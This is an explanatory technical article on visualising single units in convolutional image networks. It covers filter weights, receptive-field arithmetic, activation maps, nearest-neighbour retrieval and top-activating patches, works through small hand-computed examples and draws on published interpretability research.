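# Visualising individual units in convolutional networks: filters, activations, top-activating images, deconvolution, backpropagation and activation maximisation

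## Units, activation maps and receptive fields

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into a set of scores, usually one for each kind of object in its training data. It computes the scores through several layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled photographs rather than chosen by hand. Yann LeCun and colleagues applied the design to handwritten zip codes in 1989. It became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, when the network now called AlexNet reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gives the runner-up's error rate as 26.1%.

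AlexNet has about 60 million weights, and listing them explains very little. Visualisation methods instead aim to show the pattern that a single internal unit of a trained network responds to. Most of these methods date from 2009 to 2017. Their pictures of the same unit can look quite different, partly because they show different things about it.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A filter is a small block of weights. The layer places it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and records the sum. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech use a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a filter of 5 by 5. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so this filter has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. It fits at 28 positions in each direction, which gives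 a 28 by 28 grid of responses called the filter's activation map. Six filters give six maps, which the next layer takes in as an image with six channels.

Strictly speaking, this operation is cross-correlation, because mathematical convolution flips the filter first. Several of the visualisation methods send a signal backwards through the filter, and that step does use the flipped filter.

In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel, meaning one filter and the activation map it produces. "The unit at a position" is a single entry of that map. The last few layers of many networks are fully connected, which means each neuron has a weight for every value in the layer below. In these layers, a unit is one neuron.

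The ReLU, max(x, 0), follows the weighted sum and keeps positive values while setting negative ones to zero. Many layers then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map. In lecture slides on pooling, Batra gives the example of a filter that detects eyes. If the layer takes the filter's largest response over several nearby positions, the output no longer depends on exactly where the eye is. Pooling therefore discards the position of the maximum, called the switch, but a program can store it during the forward pass for later use.

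The main example is Zeiler and Fergus's network. It takes a 224 by 224 crop of a photograph and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, moving each filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). The result passes through a ReLU, max pooling over 3 by 3 regions with stride 2, and a step that normalises contrast across channels. Four more convolutional layers follow, the last with 256 channels, then the fully connected layers and the class scores.

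### Why deeper weights do not read as pictures

The first layer's filters are easy to visualise because they have one weight per pixel and colour, so a 7 by 7 filter can be shown as a tiny colour image. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the patch proportional to the filter gives the largest weighted sum.

A second-layer filter in the same network has 5 × 5 × 96 = 2,400 weights, each of which multiplies the output of a first-layer channel at some offset, not a pixel. If the layers only took weighted sums, the two sets of weights could be combined into a single larger filter on the pixels. ReLU and max pooling prevent this because the image determines which responses the ReLU sets to zero and which position supplies the maximum in each pooling region. The pixel pattern behind a second-layer response therefore changes from one image to the next. This is why feature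 visualisation, though common, had mostly stopped at the first layer, as Zeiler and Fergus remark.

### The backward pass

For any particular image, the gradient still provides a well-defined link between a deep unit and the pixels. It gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the unit's activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. Networks already compute gradients of the error during training to adjust the weights. For visualisation, the weights stay fixed and the gradient of the unit's activation is propagated back to the image.

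Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the recipe. Put the value 1 at the chosen unit and position, put 0 everywhere else in that layer, and propagate downwards. Each operation has its own rule:

- A convolution sends the signal from each output back to all the inputs under the filter, multiplied by the corresponding weights. An input that lay under several filter positions receives the sum.
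- A ReLU passes the signal where its input was positive in the forward pass and blocks it where the input was negative.
- Max pooling sends the whole signal to the switch and nothing to the other positions. Batra's slides call the max operation a "gradient router" for this reason.

Backpropagating from a unit to the input gives one number per pixel and colour channel. These numbers describe the unit's response exactly only for small changes to the given image, because a larger change may turn a ReLU on or off or change which value a max-pooling layer selects.

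### Receptive fields

A unit at a position depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. The size of this region follows from the kernel size k (the width of the filter or pooling window) and the stride s of each layer. Suppose that some set of outputs spans r positions of a layer's output map. The layer computed them from r′ positions of its input, where

r′ = s·r + (k − s).

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive and solve this recursion. The recursion starts with r = 1 at the chosen unit and works down layer by layer to the pixels. The solved form is often more convenient because it works upwards. The field begins at 1 pixel, and each layer adds (k − 1) times the product of all the strides below it. That product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring entries of the layer's input.

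The kernels and strides for Zeiler and Fergus's network are those listed in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014).

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Pixels between neighbouring inputs | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 |
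| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 27 + 2 × 8 = 43 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 43 + 2 × 16 = 75 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 75 + 2 × 16 = 107 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 107 + 2 × 16 = 139 |

So a first-layer unit depends on a patch 7 pixels wide, a second-layer unit on 27, and a fifth-layer unit on 139 of the image's 224. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) provides an independent check on the last figure. It describes an object detector built on this network and gives 171 pixels as the receptive field of a 3 by 3 window on the fifth-layer maps. The window is two units wider than a single unit, and each adds 16 pixels, which brings 139 to 171.

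Padding, the border of zeros that many layers add around their input, does not change the size of a unit's receptive field, but it does mean that the fields of units near the edge of a map extend past the edge of the image. With the padding that He and colleagues use, the entry at (x, y) of a fifth-layer map has a field centred on pixel (16x, 16y), so a program can locate and cut out the image patch that produced any response.

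Araujo and colleagues compute receptive field sizes of 212 pixels for the final feature map of VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception v3. They note that the receptive fields of the most recent networks on their list usually cover the entire input image.

These figures are rather loose upper bounds, though. A pixel in the middle of the field can affect the unit along many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. Luo and colleagues work out the simplest case, a one-dimensional stack of filters of width 2 with all weights equal to 1 and no ReLU. The gradient at each input pixel then equals the number of paths from that pixel to the unit, which after four layers gives 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. With more layers, the profile approaches a Gaussian curve whose width grows with the square root of the depth, whereas the theoretical field grows linearly. Fifteen layers of width-3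 filters with equal weights have a theoretical field of 31 pixels, but the standard deviation of the influence, by their formula, is only about 3.2 pixels.

Their measurements on artificial networks came fairly close to this square-root law, with a fitted exponent of 0.56 where the theory has 0.5. The derivation assumes equal or random weights, and they also report that the "effective receptive field", the region with real influence on the unit, grows during training. The exact profile of a trained unit therefore has to be measured. When a patch is cropped to a unit's full receptive field, nothing outside the crop affected the unit, and much of what is inside may hardly have mattered.

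### A network small enough to follow by hand

A one-dimensional example makes the later methods easier to compare. The input is a row of five pixels, (0, 2, 3, 1, 0). Each of the two filters is two pixels wide and has stride 1, so it fits at four positions.

Filter a has weights (1, −1). It subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from the pixel, so it responds positively where brightness falls from left to right. Its four responses are −2, −1, 2 and 1. Filter b has weights (−1, 1) and responds positively where brightness rises. Its responses are 2, 1, −2 and −1. For each filter, max pooling takes the larger response from positions 1 and 2 and the larger from positions 3 and 4. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and a single top unit takes a weighted sum of the four values, with weights (1, 2, −1, −1).

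| Pooled value | Larger response | Switch (position) | After ReLU | Top unit's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| b2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The top unit's activation is 0 + 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. Its receptive field is all five pixels. The filters span 2 pixels, pooling extends that to 3, and the top unit's two pooling positions extend it to 5.

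Zeiler and Fergus apply ReLU before pooling, whereas the small network applies it after. The pooled values are the same in either order. But with ReLU first, both of filter a's responses in the first pair would be zero, and the tie would leave the switch for a1 undefined.

### What a picture of a unit may answer

"What does this unit detect?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four, and the small network shows that their answers differ.

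If pixel values range from 0 to 3, the top unit's activation cannot exceed 6. The input (3, 3, 3, 0, 0) reaches 6 with one falling edge in the right place. The striped input (3, 0, 3, 0, 0) also reaches 6, because the extra activation it produces in a1 is offset by b1. Even in a network this small, the top unit has no single preferred input, so a method that returns one picture shows only one of several.

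Adding 1 to every pixel does not change the unit's activation, since both filters take differences. The activation also stays the same if the fall in brightness moves one pixel to the right. The input (0, 2, 3, 3, 1) still gives an activation of 2, with the switch for a2 now at position 4. Engineers call this invariance. It is hard to show in one image because it concerns a range of inputs that all give the same activation.

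Rising brightness suppresses the top unit through the two negative weights. The input (0, 3, 3, 3, 3), for example, lowers the unit's sum to −3. In a real network a ReLU usually follows, so an image that strongly suppresses a unit and an image that is merely irrelevant to it both produce an activation of exactly zero. Studying suppression therefore requires looking at the value before the ReLU.

The last question is what made the unit fire in one particular image. For (0, 2, 3, 1, 0), it was the fall from 3 to 1 between the third and fourth pixels, which contributed 4, while the rise from 0 to 2 at the left subtracted 2. We learn little from this about the striped pattern that would have excited the unit three times as much.

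### Methods that need a dataset and methods that need only the network

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) divides the methods for studying single units into dataset-centric and network-centric ones. Dataset-centric methods run images through the trained network and record how its units respond, while network-centric methods use only the network itself.

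Most of these methods use images from a dataset. An activation map shows where in one image a unit responds, and top-activating images are the examples on which it responds most strongly. Nearest-neighbour retrieval finds the images whose activations are most alike. A deconvnet projects one activation back to the pixels as a pattern. A gradient map shows how sensitive the activation is to each pixel, and guided backpropagation produces a similar but sharper map by blocking more of the signal during the backward pass. Two other methods use only the network. Displaying the weights shows what a first-layer filter looks like, and activation maximisation synthesises an image that excites the unit.

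A gradient map or a deconvnet projection needs only one image rather than a whole dataset, though people tend to choose that image by searching a dataset for strong responses.

In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) instead group visualisation methods by algorithm. Methods in the first class modify the input, for instance by covering part of it with a grey square, and measure the change in activations. Those in the second carry contributions backwards through the layers, and those in the third construct an input. This grouping shows, as the other does not, that the deconvnet, the gradient map and guided backpropagation differ mainly in how they treat the signal at a ReLU.

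However, dividing the methods by their use of data seems more useful for judging what a picture proves. A search through a dataset can only return patterns that appear in its images, so it may miss the input that a unit responds to most. Synthesis does not have this limit, but Yosinski and colleagues warn that without further constraints it tends to produce extreme pixel values and high-frequency patterns that hardly resemble natural images.

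## Displaying filter weights

The weights of a first-layer unit have the form of an image. Each first-layer filter in AlexNet, the network introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. To display the filter, a program uses the three planes of weights as the red, green and blue channels of a small image, then enlarges it.

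### From weights to colours

Because weights can be negative, the program has to rescale them to non-negative brightness values before displaying them. One common rule maps the filter's smallest weight to black and its largest to full brightness. Another maps a weight of zero to mid-grey, using 0.5 + w/(2m), where w is the weight and m is the largest absolute weight in the filter. For weights of −0.1, 0 and 0.3, the first rule gives brightnesses of 0, 0.25 and 1, and the second gives 0.33, 0.5 and 1. Here the first rule shows a pixel that has no influence on the unit as dark grey, so a reader could easily mistake it for one that suppresses the unit.

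Scaling each filter to its own range of weights makes a filter with tiny, random weights look as vivid as one with large weights. Using a single scale for the whole layer shows which filters are weak, but makes those filters almost uniformly grey.

With zero at mid-grey, the colours are fairly easy to read. Weights of 0.3 for red, 0.3 for green and −0.3 for blue appear as yellow, and yellow light raises the response there. Grey, black and white mean that the three weights are equal, so only brightness affects the response. Many networks subtract an average from the pixels before the first layer, which makes darker-than-average pixels negative. Multiplying a negative pixel by a negative weight gives a positive product, so black areas in the picture show where dark pixels raise the response.

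### Why the filter is also the preferred input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, define a unit's preferred input as the pattern of a given size that maximises its activation. They note that for a first-layer unit this pattern is proportional to the filter. The proof is short. Write the filter as a vector w, the image patch as a vector x and the bias as b, so that the unit computes w·x + b. Fix the norm of x (the square root of its sum of squares) at ρ. Let u = w/‖w‖ be the vector of length 1 that points along the filter, and split the patch into a part along u and a remainder r at right angles to it:

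x = c·u + r, with c² + ‖r‖² = ρ².

The remainder r contributes nothing to the weighted sum, so w·x = c‖w‖. The constraint allows c to be at most ρ, and c = ρ leaves r = 0. The patch that maximises the sum is therefore x = ρw/‖w‖, a scaled copy of the filter. A ReLU does not change this if the best response is positive, because it preserves the order of positive values.

However, the result depends on the constraint. If we limit each pixel to a range from 0 to 3 instead of fixing the norm, the best patch has a 3 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. This patch shows the signs of the filter's weights but not their magnitudes.

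The proof also shows how much the picture leaves out. Changing r does not affect the response, and for an AlexNet filter r can vary in 362 independent directions. A patch can therefore look very little like the filter and still excite the unit strongly, if it has enough contrast along u. The picture also omits the bias, which determines how strong a match must be for the ReLU to give a nonzero output.

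### The first layer of AlexNet

AlexNet has 96 first-layer filters. Most show parallel light and dark stripes at some orientation and spacing, and respond to edges and fine gratings. Others are soft patches of one colour or two contrasting ones. The striped filters resemble Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from the centre, and Erhan and colleagues describe them as the usual result of training on natural images. Training on handwritten digits tends to produce stroke detectors instead.

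The display also showed that AlexNet's filters had specialised in a way that Krizhevsky and colleagues had not designed. The network was too large for the memory of one graphics processor (GPU), so they split it across two, with 48 first-layer filters on each. The filters on one GPU were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. This division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the two GPUs could swap roles. Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1, a later network. According to Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*, a newsletter issue that covers *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021), the curve-related units at one stage of InceptionV1 all sit in a single branch.

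Engineers also use the picture to check training or design. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, changed the size and stride of AlexNet's first-layer filters after looking at them. But a first layer can look bad in a network that has learned something useful. Erhan and colleagues trained a deep belief network, an older kind of network that learns without labels, on small patches of natural images. Its first-layer filters lacked the clean, localised edges that the other network in their comparison had learned, but its second layer contained a mixture of Gabor-like and grating patterns. They remark that they might have dismissed the model if they had seen only the first layer.

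### Why the method stops at the first layer

A second-layer filter in Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 planes of weights, one for each first-layer channel, so it cannot be shown as a single colour image. We can display each plane as a small grey tile, which gives 96 tiles per filter and 24,576 for the layer's 256 filters. A bright square in a tile means only that a response from that channel, at that offset, raises the unit's activation. If we do not know what the channel responds to, we learn almost nothing from the square. In *Visualizing CNNs*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides, Selvaraju shows the 64 colour filters of a later AlexNet variant and describes raw higher-layer weights as "not that interesting".

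One remedy is to translate the weights back into pixels. Erhan and colleagues trace this idea to two papers by Lee and colleagues, from 2008 and 2009. If a second-layer unit has weight v₁ to the filter w₁, v₂ to w₂ and so on, its picture is the weighted sum

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

restricted to the filters with the largest weights. For a sparse deep belief network trained on natural images, the 2008 paper obtained pictures of corners in this way. The 2009 paper repeated the step, adding up second-layer pictures to show third-layer units.

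The method takes little computation, but Erhan and colleagues object that it doesn't specify how many filters to keep. Keeping only a few ignores most of the unit's connections and may give a misleading picture. In their own experiments they used 100 filters, a number they call subjective. They also object that the sum bypasses the nonlinearity between the layers.

They make the second objection more precise by comparing the weighted sum of first-layer filters with the gradient of the second-layer unit's activation. Their first-layer units apply a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to the weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient is therefore also a weighted sum of first-layer filters, but with each filter multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at that first-layer unit's current input. If no first-layer unit is saturated (on a flat end of the S), the slopes are fairly similar, and the sum without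 them points in roughly the same direction as the gradient.

ReLU networks fit this condition less well. The gradient includes only the filters that the current image activates, whereas the weighted sum includes them all. In the small network of the previous section, filters a and b are negatives of each other, so no image can make both respond positively at the same position, and a sum that includes both describes a state the network can never be in.

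Erhan and colleagues compared the weighted sums for second-layer units with inputs synthesised for the same units. The weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of the synthesised patterns, though the researchers judged this by eye and say they had no objective measure. The two kinds of picture shared features, which suggests that the strongest connections carry at least some of a second-layer unit's pattern.

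### Labelling the channels

Researchers returned to hidden-layer weights around 2020 in the Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the techniques. The simplest uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds channels whose weights vary together, to compress a filter's many input channels into three groups. Red, green and blue represent the three groups in the resulting picture. These colours are arbitrary labels, unrelated to the colours of the image.

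A picture of a filter's weights shows how they are arranged in space but not what the filter responds to. It can still reveal unexpected patterns. In networks that end by averaging each feature map into a single number, the weights of the last convolutional layers form horizontal bands. *Weight Banding* (2021) reports that the bands were so uniform that the researchers first mistook them for a bug.

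To show what a unit's weights mean, Voss and colleagues pick the input channels with the largest weights to that unit and display each channel's 5 by 5 tile beside a synthesised image that excites the channel. For a car-detecting unit, they also synthesise an image for each position of the filter, combining all the channel weights at that position. The resulting grid has windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part. They point out that one image cannot represent a position that responds to several unrelated things.

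Any such display depends on its labels. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says that the first step is to understand the units correctly, and the next is to understand the weights between them. Polysemantic units, which respond strongly to several unrelated patterns, make this difficult. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

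### Multiplying weights through layers

A unit's weights to the layer directly below it are sometimes hard to interpret. InceptionV1 has bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few before a computation-heavy convolution, and the compressed channels are often polysemantic. Voss and colleagues skip such layers by computing "expanded weights". They remove each nonlinearity or replace it with the closest linear operation, then take the gradient of the unit with respect to an earlier layer, which amounts to multiplying the weight matrices together. This method resembles the older weighted sum, but it can stop at any layer rather than continuing down to the pixels.

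Expanded weights can reveal effects that are not visible in single connections. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 takes its strongest inputs from several detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. The expanded weights show that these inputs together make the unit respond to an absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field.

They can also hide an effect completely. The small network from the previous section shows how. If we replace its max pooling with averaging and drop the ReLU, the top unit becomes a weighted sum of the five pixels with weights (1, 0, 0.5, 0, −1.5). The fourth pixel has an expanded weight of zero and appears irrelevant. Yet in the real network, raising that pixel from 0 to 3 changes the activation as follows:

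| Other four pixels | Activation with fourth pixel at 0 | Activation with fourth pixel at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All 3 | 3 | 0 |

The pixel excites the unit in one context and suppresses it in the other, and the linear version averages the two effects to nothing.

Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1's boundary detectors. These units respond where fine texture gives way to smooth texture, in either direction. They receive input from units that each detect one direction, so fine texture on a given side excites the boundary detector by one route and inhibits it by another. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, although fine texture strongly affects the unit. Voss and colleagues suggest looking instead at the gradient for particular images, or at the largest gradient any image can produce.

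### What the weights showed about curve detectors

The most thorough use of weights is in the study of a family of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. The units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves, and three of those arguments rely on weights and connections.

The first comes from the units' inputs. The layer below contains simpler curve detectors, and the weights from one of these to a full curve detector form a 5 by 5 tile. When the two units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the tile trace out a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit is therefore excited at each point along its curve by a small curve that runs in the same direction. When the two units prefer opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are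 negative. The whole arrangement rotates with the preferred orientation from one member of the family to the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe such symmetric connections between transformed copies of a feature in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, as something networks learn without any instruction to do so.

The second argument is that the units in the next layer that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces, as one would expect if their inputs signal curves.

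For the third, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand, following the scheme they had read from InceptionV1. They then compared its units with the originals on artificial curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This is probably the best evidence from weights, because a mistaken reading would likely have produced a network that failed. But a comparison on curves doesn't test what else the original units might respond to.

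That gap is hard to close from the weights alone. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing in the large weights, but they did not understand the role of many smaller ones. They do not rule out a rare second stimulus. Their tiles also show the product of a bottleneck's weights and those of the following convolution, which ignores the ReLU between them.

### Inhibition

Weights are particularly useful for showing what suppresses a unit. Above the first layer, the inputs to a filter have usually passed through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so the sign of a weight shows whether its input raises or lowers the unit's sum. The unit's output after its own ReLU is less informative, because it can be zero whether the inputs suppress the unit or have no effect on it.

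Olah and colleagues found a good example among InceptionV1's dog detectors. Over several layers, one group of units responds to dog heads facing left, a mirrored group responds to heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Later units combine the two and respond to heads facing either way. The photographs that most strongly activate a left-facing unit could not reveal this inhibition, because they would show dogs facing left with or without it.

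The curve detectors' negative weights agree with their measured behaviour. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran the ImageNet photographs through one of the ten units and recorded its value before the ReLU. The value averaged about −200, and the unit fired for only 11% of the photographs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation, which fits the inhibition from opposing curve detectors in the layer below. Photographs without curves tended to give values nearer zero.

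The photographs were necessary here because a lower unit's effect depends on its activation as well as its weight. A large negative weight matters little if the lower unit is almost never active, and the weights do not show how often it is active.

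## Activation maps and nearest-neighbour retrieval

A unit's activation map changes with each photograph, although its weights stay the same. To display the map, a program runs the photograph through the network and draws each number in the unit's output grid as a grey square, usually with brighter squares for stronger responses.

### Reading one map

Yosinski and colleagues trained a network nearly identical to AlexNet. Its input is 227 pixels wide, and its fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 activation map. They show these maps as small grey images in a 16 by 16 grid. The order of the images is arbitrary, but positions within each image correspond to positions in the input photograph.

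The program has to enlarge a map to compare it with the photograph. The first layer moves its filters 4 pixels at a time and two pooling layers each double the spacing, so neighbouring entries of a fifth-layer map lie 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 pixels apart in the image. If we count rows and columns from zero, an entry's position in pixels is 16 times its index plus 17. The entry in column 4 and row 2 belongs 81 pixels from the left edge and 49 from the top. A program that stretches the 13 × 13 map over the 227 × 227 image puts the outermost entries about 9 pixels too close to the edge.

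The bright area is usually coarser than the pattern that caused it. Each entry has a receptive field 163 pixels wide, by the rule in the first section. A strong response means something within that field excited the unit, most likely near the middle, where pixels tend to have the most influence. The fields of adjacent entries overlap by 147 pixels, so a single eye or wheel can excite several entries at once.

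Pooling also loses some position information, as it did in the small network of the first section. Many programs smooth the enlarged map, which turns the squares into a soft-edged patch. The outline of that patch comes from the smoothing and doesn't trace the object.

A unit's response means little unless it is compared with the same unit's other responses. Yosinski and colleagues averaged the activations of first-layer edge filters over the ImageNet validation photographs and found a mean of 90 for the five filters with the broadest stripes and 5.4 for the five with the finest. The brightness scale therefore matters as much for activation maps as it does for filter weights. On a shared scale, the maps of the fine-striped filters would look almost black even where those units respond well above their average.

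One advantage of the display is that it can be complete. This network has a single path from input to output, so the maps of any one layer contain all the information used to compute the class scores. In a network with parallel branches, such as InceptionV1, the maps of one branch contain only part of it.

### Live maps from a camera

A bright patch over a face doesn't show whether the unit responded to the eyes, the skin colour or the round outline. To find out, one can change the scene and watch the map. In *Playing with Convnets* (2014), Yosinski and Lipson let conference visitors do this with a video camera connected to a trained network.

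The program that followed in 2015 shows the maps of any layer while the camera runs. When the user selects a unit, its map appears enlarged beside three sets of nine pictures: synthesised images that excite the unit, the training patches on which it responds most strongly, and deconvnet projections of those patches. The program computes the maps live but loads the sets of nine from stored files, because those take too long to compute. Yosinski (2015) reports in *Deep Visualization Toolbox* that searching 1.3 million training images for every unit's top nine took 40 hours.

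The best-known example is unit 151 of the fifth convolutional layer, which responds to faces even though ImageNet has no face class. Yosinski and colleagues changed the scene in front of the camera and loaded other photographs, and found that the unit still responded when the face's size, pose, lighting and surroundings changed. It also responded to a cat and to lions. Its nine top training patches are all human faces, so a person who saw only those would have defined the category too narrowly.

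Unit 2 of the same layer responds most strongly to dog faces, but its map also lit up over the flowers on a blanket in the picture. Neither the nine top patches nor their deconvnet projections contain flowers, and the synthesised images show them only in part.

Other units in the fourth and fifth layers responded to text, fruit or shoulders. Yosinski and colleagues had expected the network to spread such concepts over many units, and were surprised by how often a single unit corresponded to a natural part of a scene. They add that some units match no such part, and that the network may divide the visual world differently from people.

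The layers also differed in how steady their activations were on webcam input. A typical webcam view contains none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and no single class score was high, but the scores varied a good deal, often because of camera noise alone. The two fully connected layers before the class scores were similarly sensitive, while the fifth convolutional layer was much steadier.

This is fairly direct evidence of invariance, since the user can turn their head or dim a lamp and see whether the response stays. But Yosinski and colleagues give no figures for how far a face can turn or shrink before the response drops. The test also covers only what somebody thinks to show the camera, and the flowers on the blanket seem to have been found by chance.

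Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, raises a more basic doubt in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, where she objects that many explanations can fit the same behaviour and people may just pick the one they want to be correct. In the same article, Yosinski uses the program to find which parts of the picture affect the face unit most, and concludes that darker eyes and rosier lips would make it respond more strongly. Somebody could test that with make-up, and a wrong account of the unit should fail some tests like this. An account that passed would still not show what else the unit might respond to.

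### Finding the nearest images

Units in fully connected layers have no activation map, because each produces a single number per image. AlexNet's last hidden layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers in arbitrary order, which is hard to interpret by eye. Nearest-neighbour retrieval instead compares an image's list with the lists for other images.

The program first runs a whole collection of images through the network and stores each image's activations as a vector. It then does the same for a new image, the query, and computes the Euclidean distance from the query's vector q to each stored vector x:

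d(q, x) = √((q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (qₙ − xₙ)²)

Finally, it sorts the collection by distance and returns the closest images.

Krizhevsky and colleagues retrieved images by the Euclidean distance between their 4,096 activations in AlexNet's last hidden layer. They used five test photographs as queries and showed the nearest training photographs beside each. The retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in a variety of poses, and most of the retrieved photographs were not close to their query in pixel values. A full search of the roughly 1.2 million training images needs about 5 billion squared differences per query.

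Pixel distance gives different neighbours because it compares each pixel only with the one in the same place. To see how large the effect can be in the small network, we can compare a query, the striped row (0, 3, 0, 3, 0), with the same stripes moved by one pixel and with a uniform grey.

| Candidate | Distance in pixels | Distance in the four pooled values |
|---|---|---|
| Moved stripes (3, 0, 3, 0, 3) | 6.71 | 0 |
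| Uniform grey (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 3.35 | 6 |

The grey row is the nearer neighbour by pixel distance, although it has no stripes. In the pooled layer after the ReLU, both striped rows give (3, 3, 3, 3) and the grey row gives (0, 0, 0, 0), so the other striped row becomes the nearer neighbour. The same thing happens when an elephant stands a little further to the left in one photograph than in another. The background makes pixel distance even less reliable for photographs, because it often fills most of the frame and so dominates the distance.

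### Why the neighbours do not describe one unit

Suppose a layer has three units. The query's activations are (4, 0, 2), image A's are (4, 1, 0) and image B's are (0, 1, 2).

| Unit | Query | Image A | Image B | Squared difference for A | Squared difference for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 5 | 17 |

The distances are √5 = 2.24 for A and √17 = 4.12 for B, so retrieval returns A. But the third unit is inactive on A and as active on B as on the query. Someone who compared the query with its nearest neighbour to learn what this unit responds to would be studying an image that doesn't activate it. With 4,096 units, any single unit usually affects the distance much less than it does here.

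The neighbours also depend on the scale of each unit, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the third unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3. The unit's activations triple, but the class scores stay the same because the ReLU lets the two changes cancel. The query becomes (4, 0, 6) and B becomes (0, 1, 6), while A stays at (4, 1, 0). A is now 6.08 away and B is still 4.12 away, so retrieval returns B. Two networks that classify every image identically can therefore give different nearest neighbours.

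More generally, nearest-neighbour retrieval cannot identify which directions in the space are the actual units, because rotating the axes does not change distances. If we replaced units 1 and 3 with (u₁ + u₃)/√2 and (u₁ − u₃)/√2, every image would keep the same neighbours at the same distances.

Retrieval can still provide evidence about the invariance of a whole layer. If elephants in different poses are close together, pose changed the layer's activations less than most other differences between photographs did. This finding is relative, because every query has a nearest neighbour, however distant. The neighbours could also be close because they share either the elephant or the dry grass around it. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the class scores, so training probably pulls photographs of one class together there, whatever they share. For scenes that contain no ImageNet class,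 the neighbours may not be stable, given how much camera noise changed the activations of the fully connected layers in the webcam tests.

Selvaraju describes a related display, which reduces each image's 4,096 numbers to two, using principal component analysis or a more complex method called t-SNE, and plots the image at that point. This gives an overview of the collection without choosing a query, but like nearest-neighbour retrieval, it describes the layer as a whole rather than individual units.

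To study the third unit alone, we have to drop the other two coordinates and rank images by the unit's activation. An image with an activation of 9 then comes first, B second and A, where the activation is 0, last. If we ranked by closeness to the query, whose value on this unit is 2, A would come ahead of the image with an activation of 9. Ranking by activation needs no query, and is the same as searching for top-activating images.

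## Top-activating images and patches

Ranking a dataset by activation takes one pass through the network, and the same pass can serve every unit at once. For a unit in a convolutional layer, the program does the following:

1. Run an image through the network and find the largest value in the unit's activation map.
2. Record the value, the image it came from, and its row and column in the map.
3. Repeat for every image in the dataset, keeping only the k records with the largest values.
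4. For each record, crop the image to the receptive field of the unit at the recorded position.

This gives a row of k patches, usually with the strongest response first. For a fully connected neuron, the program shows whole images.

The crop for the fifth-layer entry located in the previous section (column 4, row 2 in Yosinski and colleagues' network) covers pixel columns 0 to 162 and rows −32 to 130. Its first 32 rows lie above the photograph, so the program has to fill them with grey or show a shorter patch.

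### Choices that affect the ranking

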